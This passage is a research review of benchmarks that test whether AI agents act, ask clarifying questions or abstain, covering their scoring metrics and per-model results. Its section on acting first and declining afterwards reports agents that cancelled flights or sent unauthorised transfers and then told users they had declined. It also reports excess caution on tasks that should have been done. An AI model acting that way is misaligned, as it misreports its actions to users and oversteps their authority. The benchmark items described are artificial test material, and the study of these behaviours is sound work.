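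The rest of the gap may come from the choice of items and from differences between the two teams' GPT-5.4 runs. The recall figure covers all 200 conversations with a missing argument, including those where the value was needed only for a lookup and a guess would do little harm. As for the runs, Liu and Han got an official accuracy with a missing argument of 31.5%, which rose to 45.0% after they told the model not to ask. Zhao and colleagues got 41.5%, which is closer to the second figure, so the model may have been readier to act in their run for some unreported reason.

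Zhao and colleagues found 36 tasks in τ²-bench where the user withholds information until asked. GPT-5.4 asked a question in all of them, but this is an easy standard to meet, and xLAM-2 8B also met it.

Looking things up isn't evidence of restraint either. When *From Evidence to Action* (2026) added distractors to cases with missing evidence, three model configurations made 1.0–1.2 more lookups per case, with no detectable change in how often they acted. This is a reason to doubt that models that check more also guess less, even though Qwen3.8-Max made a lookup on 132 of the 149 incomplete turns where it held back.

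### Eight reasons not to act

For *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built new pairs instead of taking them from an existing benchmark. (This is not the Liu of Liu and Han.) GPT-5.4 wrote the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them, which produced 263 pairs in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair differ by one change to the request, the data or the tools, which gives the agent one of eight reasons not to act. The last column averages the 17 models' published scores.

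| Reason | Example | Average paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A required detail is missing | "Send the patient's record", with no patient named | 51% |
| The request is ambiguous | "Clean up my Gmail" | 39% |
| The conditions contradict each other | A nonstop flight with at least one stop | 33% |
| The stakes are high | Posting one's salary to the whole company | 36% |
| No tool can do it | A Slack message, with only email tools | 67% |
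| A necessary tool fails | One step always returns an error | 56% |
| The evidence conflicts | The user says 2 p.m., the calendar says 3 p.m. | 28% |
| A risk comes to light | Files to delete carry a "do not delete" tag | 55% |

Three of the researchers rated 94–98% of a sample of 100 pairs as well designed, and three outside raters gave similar figures for 40 more. The high-stakes category is still debatable. In one of its pairs, the user explicitly asks the agent to permanently delete everything in a folder, and the agent fails if it obeys without confirming.

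Half the pairs ask for an action and half for information. For action requests, software called the commit check searches the log for calls that would carry out the action, and then an LLM judge, GPT-5.4, reads only the agent's final message. On the twin where the agent shouldn't act, the agent passes if it made none of those calls and also declined, asked or pointed out the problem. The judge alone grades information requests. It disagreed with the majority of human raters on 4 of 200 replies in one comparison and 2 of 80 in another.

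The table gives results for nine of the 17 models. "Missing parameter" is the paired accuracy for requests with a missing detail, and "insufficient tools" is the paired accuracy for requests that no tool can serve.

| Model | Right when it should act | Right when it shouldn't | Paired accuracy | Missing parameter | Insufficient tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% | 69.4% | 96.7% |
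| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% | 55.3% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.1% | 66.4% | 53.4% | 57.9% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4% | 61.1% | 52.5% | 60.5% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.9% | 67.8% | 48.7% | 51.4% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% | 34.2% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.0% | 42.8% | 36.9% | 51.6% | 55.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 52.0% | 33.4% | 51.8% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4o | 82.1% | 44.2% | 33.0% | 43.8% | 38.0% |

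The best score, 59.5%, is better than it sounds, because a model has to get both twins right to pass a pair. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 both have a balanced accuracy of about 78%. A model that was right 78% of the time on each twin, with unrelated mistakes, would pass about 61% of pairs. The two models are effectively tied, with Gemini passing 35 pairs that Opus failed and Opus passing 36 that Gemini failed.

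The two models got there differently. In the last column, for insufficient tools, Opus scored 80.0% and Gemini 96.7%. Opus lost its points on the complete twins, and both models correctly declined in every pair whose complete twin they had passed, so the gap doesn't show that Opus was worse at recognising when it couldn't do the job. Each column rests on fewer than 40 pairs, so one pair is worth about three points.

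Most of the 17 models did better when tools were insufficient than when a parameter was missing. On the Berkeley conversations, the reverse was usually true. A likely reason is that AgentAbstain removes a tool only if nothing else can replace it, whereas Berkeley's simulators often allow the task to be completed another way. AgentAbstain also accepts either a question or a refusal, while recall on the Berkeley conversations counts only refusals when a tool is missing.

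### Acting first and declining afterwards

On the twins where agents shouldn't act, Liu and colleagues checked separately whether the agent withheld the action and whether it told the user so. Agents did both in 59.9% of runs and neither in 19.7%. In 17.8% they withheld the action but never explained that anything was wrong, which would leave the user waiting. In the remaining 2.6%, or 115 runs, they took the action and then told the user that they had declined or needed clarification.

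That last group is small but contains some of the worst outcomes. Seven models cancelled a user's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 sent unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. These two models acted first and declined afterwards in roughly one in ten runs where an action was at stake.

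A judge reading only the final message would pass all 115 of these runs, and a commit check alone would pass the silent ones. The choice matters most for Kimi K2.5, which silently withheld the action in 37.6% of its runs. If silence counted as a pass, as it does in Liu and Han's measurement, the model's paired accuracy would rise from 33.5% to 57.6%.

Agents can fail even after receiving the information that should have stopped them. When the reason not to act appeared only in a tool result, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received that result.

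### How far the scores carry over to other prompts and newer models

Liu and colleagues also added a strict clause to the system message, telling the agent to check that the request is clear, consistent and achievable, and to refuse or ask if it isn't. They wrote the clause with the eight categories in mind, so it helps the models more than an ordinary developer's prompt would. The starting scores below differ slightly from those above because they counted unusable runs differently.

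| Model | Right when it should act | Right when it shouldn't | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% → 84.7% | 44.0% → 75.1% | 40.1% → 62.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.9% → 87.6% | 43.0% → 67.0% | 36.9% → 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.1% → 56.4% | 79.0% → 92.9% | 59.1% → 51.2% |

With the clause, Gemini 3 Flash rose from near the bottom of the ranking to above the best default score, so these models can score higher than 59.5%. Opus, which was already cautious, did worse overall. Without the complete twins, the test would have shown only Opus's 14-point improvement, not the 20 points it lost on tasks it should have carried out.

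The newest models in AgentAbstain are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three have since been succeeded, so we can infer little from the scores about the best current models. Newer models don't necessarily do better, either. GPT-5.5 had higher paired accuracy than GPT-5.4 because it acted more often when it should, but it was slightly worse at abstaining when it should. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored lower than V3.2 (36.9% against 41.4%). Its sensitivity $d'$ was almost the same (1.32 against 1.27), but it was more inclined to act.

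## Simulated users and the quality of questions

On the paired Berkeley conversations, "How many people is it for?" and "Could you give me more details?" earn the same credit because both count as holding back. The difference only shows when the user answers. A scripted user can't answer either question, so some test makers use a simulated user, a language model that plays the user and responds to the tested model.

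### How a simulated user works

The test maker writes instructions that only the simulated user sees. For a restaurant booking, they might contain:

- a hidden goal: a table for four at Da Nino on Friday at eight
- other facts it may reveal: half past seven would also do
- rules for revealing them: open with only the restaurant and the day, give other details only when the assistant asks, and make nothing up
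- an end condition: stop once the assistant confirms a booking or says it can't make one

The simulated user then writes "A table at Da Nino on Friday, please", which leaves out the time and the party size. A scripted user would send "four people at eight" next, whatever the model had done. The simulated user's next message depends on the model:

- If the model asks for both details, it gets both.
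- If it asks only for the time, it learns only the time. It then has to ask again or guess the party size.
- If Da Nino is full at eight and the model says so, the user can accept half past seven.
- If the model books for two at 19:00 and reports this, the user can object and the model can repair the mistake. If it says only "Your table is booked", the user has nothing to correct.

The best-known test of this kind is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which is built around customer service for a shop and an airline. A written scenario guides the simulated customer, and the agent has tools, a database and a policy to follow. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the agent never sees the customer's instructions and the customer never sees the tool calls, so the agent has to tell the customer what it found. The conversation ends when the simulated customer writes a reserved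 stop marker or the agent reaches its action limit, which was 30 in the original experiments.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) describes how software then scores the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. The final database must match the correct one, and the agent's messages must contain the information the customer wanted. This scoring rewards asking questions only indirectly. An agent that correctly guesses a party of four passes, and so does one that asks six needless questions but finishes in time.

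The simulated customer's wording also varies from run to run, so one success may be luck. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced a reliability measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at the same task. If it succeeded in $c$ of $n$ attempts, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

*T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) used this measure on bookings and other services. Gemma 4 31B had a 61% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 41% chance of succeeding all three times. Another Gemma 4 model played the user, and all four Gemma models tested had a better chance than Claude Opus 4.6 of succeeding at least once. This may be because Gemma models perform better with a simulated user from their own family. Repeating the test with a user model from another family would show whether that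 is the reason.

### Measuring a good question

A good question requests missing information. Over a whole conversation, the questions should also cover everything that is missing, take few turns, and stop once the model has enough information.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, combine the first two requirements in a score called Ask-F1:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{questions that target a missing fact}}{\text{questions asked}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{missing facts found}}{\text{missing facts}},$$

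$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

A model that asks 50 questions and finds four of five missing facts has 80% recall but 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, also measure speed. Let $P$ be the set of missing facts, $R$ the ones the model recovers, and $t_p$ the turn on which it recovers fact $p$. Then

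$$\text{recall} = \frac{|R|}{|P|}, \qquad \text{average turns} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{p \in R} t_p, \qquad \text{adjusted recall} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in R} \frac{1}{\log_2(t_p + 1)}.$$

In adjusted recall, a fact counts as 1 if the model recovers it on the first turn, 0.63 on the second and 0.5 on the third.

Suppose the time and party size are missing, and the model asks three questions in separate turns: "What time?", "Inside or outside?" and "How many people?" The user doesn't care about the seating. Two of the three questions target a missing fact, so precision is 2/3, and recall is 2/2. Ask-F1 is therefore 0.8. The model recovers the facts on turns 1 and 3, so the average is 2 turns and the adjusted recall is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. Here is how that compares with other ways of handling the request:

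| What the model does | Ask-F1 | Recall | Average turns | Adjusted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the time, the seating, then the party size | 0.80 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| Asks for the time, then the party size | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Asks for the time, then books for two | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Asks for both in one message | 0.67 or 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The average number of turns covers only the facts a model recovered, so the model that guesses the party size still gets a perfect average of one turn. This measure is useful only when reported with recall.

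The last row has two values for Ask-F1 because the score depends on how the grader counts "What time, and for how many?" HiL-Bench matches each question to at most one missing fact and returns only that answer. A model that sensibly asks for two facts at once therefore has to ask again for the second. ClarEval's measures, by contrast, favour combining questions.

Ask-F1 also doesn't penalize redundant questions. Its precision counts every question that targets a missing fact as correct, even if the model already has the answer. A model could ask for the time five times in different words without losing any precision.

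ClarEval tests models on programming requests. GPT-4o removed the goal or a constraint from each request, or replaced a precise term with a vague one, such as "sort" with "organize". The system message told the models to ask if anything was unclear, so the test measures how well they ask when instructed to. GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing facts in an average of 1.49 turns, and Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93% in 1.90. CodeLlama 70B took fewer turns than Claude, at 1.60, but recovered only 39% of the facts.

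Qwen2.5-Coder took the most turns, at 2.40. Li, Wu and Chang found that it often asked about one missing detail and raised another only after getting an answer, whereas GPT5-Coder tended to put its questions in one message.

The published adjusted recalls don't follow the formula exactly. GPT5-Coder's 0.722 comes from using its average number of turns in the formula instead of the turn for each fact, and the other models' scores fit the same shortcut. The correct values would normally be somewhat higher. The paper's breakdown by type of ambiguity is also unreliable because it prints identical figures for two measures.

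### Gaps that appear during the work

In the restaurant example, the model could notice both gaps before doing anything. HiL-Bench, which Scale AI released in April 2026, covers gaps that an agent discovers only as it works. It has 150 software engineering tasks and 150 database queries from older benchmarks. People edited each task to add three to five "blockers": missing information (42%), ambiguous requests (36%) and contradictions (22%). For example, a query might ask for "quick pit stops" without defining "quick".

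When the agent asks a question, Llama 3.3 70B compares it with the blockers' descriptions and sample questions. If the question matches a blocker, the agent gets an answer that a person wrote in advance. Otherwise it gets the fixed reply "irrelevant question".

Trinh and colleagues checked that the blockers mattered. Models had to solve the tasks no more than 5% of the time when they couldn't ask questions, and at least one model had to solve them close to 90% of the time when given all the answers. Finding the blockers also had to require exploration. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers in database tasks when it could inspect the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

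The first four models to be tested solved 75–89% of the tasks when they had complete information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide what to ask. The table includes some later models, and a task counts as solved there if the model succeeded at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Solved | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 36% | 50% | 42% |
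| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 40% | 49% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 39% | 48% | 43% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15% | 62% | 29% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 53% | 25% | 34% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 56% | 18% | 28% |

GPT-5.5 found twice as many blockers as GPT-5.4 with the same precision. This looks like better judgement, because a model that simply asked more questions would probably have lost precision.

An LLM judge sorted more than 3,600 failures into types. The GPT models mostly failed by acting on false beliefs. When asked to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but only 36% of them matched a blocker.

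Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. In runs where it had nobody to ask, this accounted for nine failures, or 45% of those in one category. When it could ask, this accounted for eight out of 20. The researchers treat the behaviour as a signature of the model. The pattern may be real, but the evidence is weak because there are so few cases.

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B to ask better questions using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for good results. The model got +0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and −0.1 for each one that was irrelevant or repeated a resolved point, plus a final reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. After training, precision, recall and the share of solved tasks all rose. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice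 versa, although each test set had only 30 tasks.

The reward treats a needless question as cheap. If a question has probability $p$ of targeting an unresolved blocker, its expected immediate reward is

$$0.3p - 0.1(1-p),$$

which is positive whenever $p$ is above 25%. In a task with four blockers, the final bonus lowers that threshold to about 15%. A developer whose users dislike interruptions would probably want a larger penalty.

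HiL-Bench was also designed so that guessing nearly always fails. Its rules don't allow a blocker to be a detail that an experienced developer could guess, such as a program retrying three times after an error. Every task has blockers, so the main test has no versions of its tasks with nothing missing, which would show whether a model that has learned to ask also avoids asking when it doesn't need to.

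### Knowing how much is missing

Since people leave out several things at once, a model needs to stop asking at the right point. An earlier benchmark, QuestBench, used problems in which a single missing value is enough to determine the answer, so the right number of questions was always one. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) extended it to problems that may need several values.

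They call a set of facts sufficient if learning them always settles the answer, and $k$ is the size of the smallest sufficient set. Suppose an animal can swim and might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Knowing whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers is enough to identify any of the four, so $k = 3$. But if the first answer is that it has gills, it must be the shark, and the model should stop asking questions.

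Their main measure, final sufficiency, is whether the model has learned enough to determine the answer, regardless of what it answers. This prevents a lucky guess from counting as good questioning. On an older medical benchmark, a model with 30 billion parameters got 60–70% of cases right without asking anything.

On logic puzzles with missing facts, models claimed that nothing was missing in only 0.6% of the problems. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model picked exactly the right pair of facts more than 40% of the time, and telling the models how many facts they needed helped only a little.

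Models often stopped asking before they knew enough. Persistence mattered more as the number of missing facts grew. The correlation between how many turns a model took and how often it got enough information rose from 0.19 for problems with one missing fact to 0.66 for the harder ones. A bad first question usually did little damage if the second was good. For 12 of 14 models, the share of these conversations in which the model got enough information was within five percentage points of the share for conversations with a good first question. The comparison leaves out conversations in which both questions were bad, so it shows that models can recover from a bad first question but not how often they do.

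Models often got more of the information they needed when they spread the same number of questions over several turns. This conflicts with ClarEval, which favors asking everything at once. The right choice probably depends on whether one answer affects the next question. The time and party size of a booking are independent, so a model should ask for both in one message. In the medical problems, whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic determines which examination comes next, and models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate even if they eventually got all the information.

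An assistant also has to use the answers to its questions correctly. When Huang and colleagues gave several models the same finished dialogue from a guessing game and asked each for the answer, stronger models identified the object more often. If an assistant asks for the party size and then books for the wrong number, a test of its questions alone would miss the error.

These were mostly formal puzzles in which the model was given a list of the facts it might ask for, much like the arguments in a tool specification. They also treated all questions as equally burdensome for the user, though a party size is easier to provide than a passport number.

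### How often current models ask

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) tested much newer models as computer-use agents, which operate websites through a browser. In each of the 74 tasks, the agent must either find information on live websites or take an action, such as sending an offer to a freelancer on a copy of a real site.

GPT-5.6-terra played 44 people, including older adults and experts in a field. It saw the original instruction and rewrote it as each person might, often leaving things out or adding wishes. Agents could ask the simulated user up to five questions. They met 69% of the requirements on average when they received the original instruction, but 44% when the simulated users made the request.

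The table shows how often agents asked a simulated user with a persona at least one question, and how many of their questions were about a requirement the user had left out.

| Model | Asked, information tasks | Asked, action tasks | Questions | Targeted an omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 53.5% | 158 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 49.3% | 122 | 27% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 40.3% | 96 | 21% |
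| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 31.2% | 65 | 42% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.3% | 27.1% | 64 | 23% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6% | 22.9% | 55 | 36% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.3% | 16.7% | 31 | 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 6.4% | 9 | 33% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 9 | 33% |

Users left out the most details on information tasks, yet only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked any questions in more than 5% of those runs. GPT-6 Astra asked the most questions, but only about 24 of them were about something the user had left out, compared with about 27 of DeepSeek's 65.

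Of all 609 questions, 24% targeted an omitted requirement, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Some of the 53% were probably justified, so there may have been less over-asking than these figures suggest. Agents asked something, mostly to confirm, in 78% of runs where the user had asked to review an action first, compared with 16% where the user simply asked them to act. "Shall I send the offer at $1,800?" repeats something the user has said, but it's a good question if the user wants to check the price before the agent makes a call that changes something outside the conversation.

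To measure over-asking fairly, a tester would have to separate such confirmations from needless questions. The grader also has to know what the user has said. Two people checked the LLM judge's labels for this on the information tasks and agreed with 88% and 85% of them. Most of the labels were "yes", though, so chance would produce much of that agreement (kappa was 0.47 and 0.20).

HiL-Bench's precision metric has a similar weakness. The benchmark gives the same reply, "irrelevant question", to pointless questions, questions that are too broad and sensible questions that the test makers didn't think of. Low precision can therefore come from over-asking, vague wording or an incomplete list of blockers.

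### When the simulated user gives a bad answer

Li, Cao and colleagues found that 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that weren't in the original task, and 9% conflicted with it. The first figure is high partly because the researchers told the simulated user to answer in whatever way was plausible for that person when the instruction didn't settle a question.

When a model asks about something the hidden goal doesn't cover, the simulated user may make up an answer. A real user might do the same, but the software still scores the result against the original task. Suppose the goal is to book a table at a restaurant called Da Nino, with no mention of seating. The model asks, "Inside or outside?" and the simulated user answers "outside". Da Nino has no outdoor tables, so the model reports this and books nothing. It fails, but it would have passed if it had booked the table without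 asking.

In a similar case in the study, an agent asked simulated users which year they meant. All four answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four runs failed. With the original instruction, the agent asked nothing and passed.

The researchers also required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. With the persona users, its average completion hardly changed, from 43.4% to 42.1%. In the FAIL-TaLMs experiment, by contrast, access to a person greatly improved results when a detail was missing.

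On the 36 action tasks with the original, complete instruction, GPT-6 Astra's successes fell from 21 to 17. Five tasks went from pass to fail and one went from fail to pass, a split that could easily be chance. In each of the five new failures, the simulated user had added a constraint that wasn't in the instruction, such as asking the agent to send a message before hiring someone. These failures show how a bad answer can make asking look harmful, but they are weak evidence of what would happen with a real user, who knows what they want.

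Bad answers from simulated users explain little of the overall drop in completion, because agents asked so rarely. By the LLM judge's count, the simulated user gave wrong information in 1.5% of the information runs that lost points and 4.1% of the action runs. The judge was the same model that played the users, so it was judging its own answers. Simulated users caused a bigger problem by changing the task. In 11% of the runs that lost points, the agent stopped because the user had asked for a draft or a chance to review, and the software counted this as a failure.

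Simulated users also don't talk like people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people take the place of τ-bench's simulated customers. According to a summary by Li, Cao and colleagues, the simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the people, and gave more complete information at the start. A user who supplies the details up front leaves the model less to ask about, so a model that rarely asks may do better on τ-bench than with real customers.

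### Controlling the answers

The most direct remedy is to write the answers in advance. ClarEval's simulated user is a lookup table that matches keywords in the model's question to a stored reply. If nothing matches, the reply is that the user has no specific requirements and the model should follow standard best practices. The simulated user can't invent a preference, and the same question always gets the same answer.

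A lookup table can give a bad answer if it fails to recognise a good question. Li, Wu and Chang had GPT-4o check 200 turns from the two strongest models, and it agreed with the table on 96.5% of them. Of the 89 questions that GPT-4o classed as valid, the table missed five, including one about "data hygiene" instead of null values. In those cases the simulated user told the model that it had no specific requirements when it did, and a model that relied on that answer would guess.

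HiL-Bench's matching model is more flexible about wording. When it accepted a question, people agreed 97% of the time, and it accepted 91% of the questions that people considered valid. If it recognised too few valid questions on a task, the researchers added more sample wordings. But a reasonable question can still get the reply "irrelevant question", which no real colleague would give, and from which the model being tested can infer that the gap it asked about isn't on the list.

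Fixed answers also make the user unrealistically direct. They can't easily handle Cohen's example of a user who asks for the earliest time available. A compromise is to let a language model write the replies while restricting the facts it can use. Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, did this with 18 retail tasks from τ-bench. Software releases one customer fact at a time, only when the agent asks for it, and records each release. The researchers can therefore see what the agent learned without interpreting the conversation. *AppWorld-UL* also limits what its simulated user knows. GPT-5 completed 38.2% of the *AppWorld-UL* tasks.

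People should also check the instructions before running the test. After their first batch of runs, Hsu and Lu found that 8 of their 18 tasks didn't match the originals, and in every case the error was in what the customer knew. They corrected these and reran 384 trials. Their rule was that the customer could reveal anything in the source task but could not invent anything.

Even with these controls, it wasn't always clear whether an agent failed to get a fact because it asked badly or because the simulated user answered badly. Someone has to read the question and the answer together to find out. A tester could do this for every failed run in which the model asked something, and report the results with and without the runs in which the simulated user contradicted the task.
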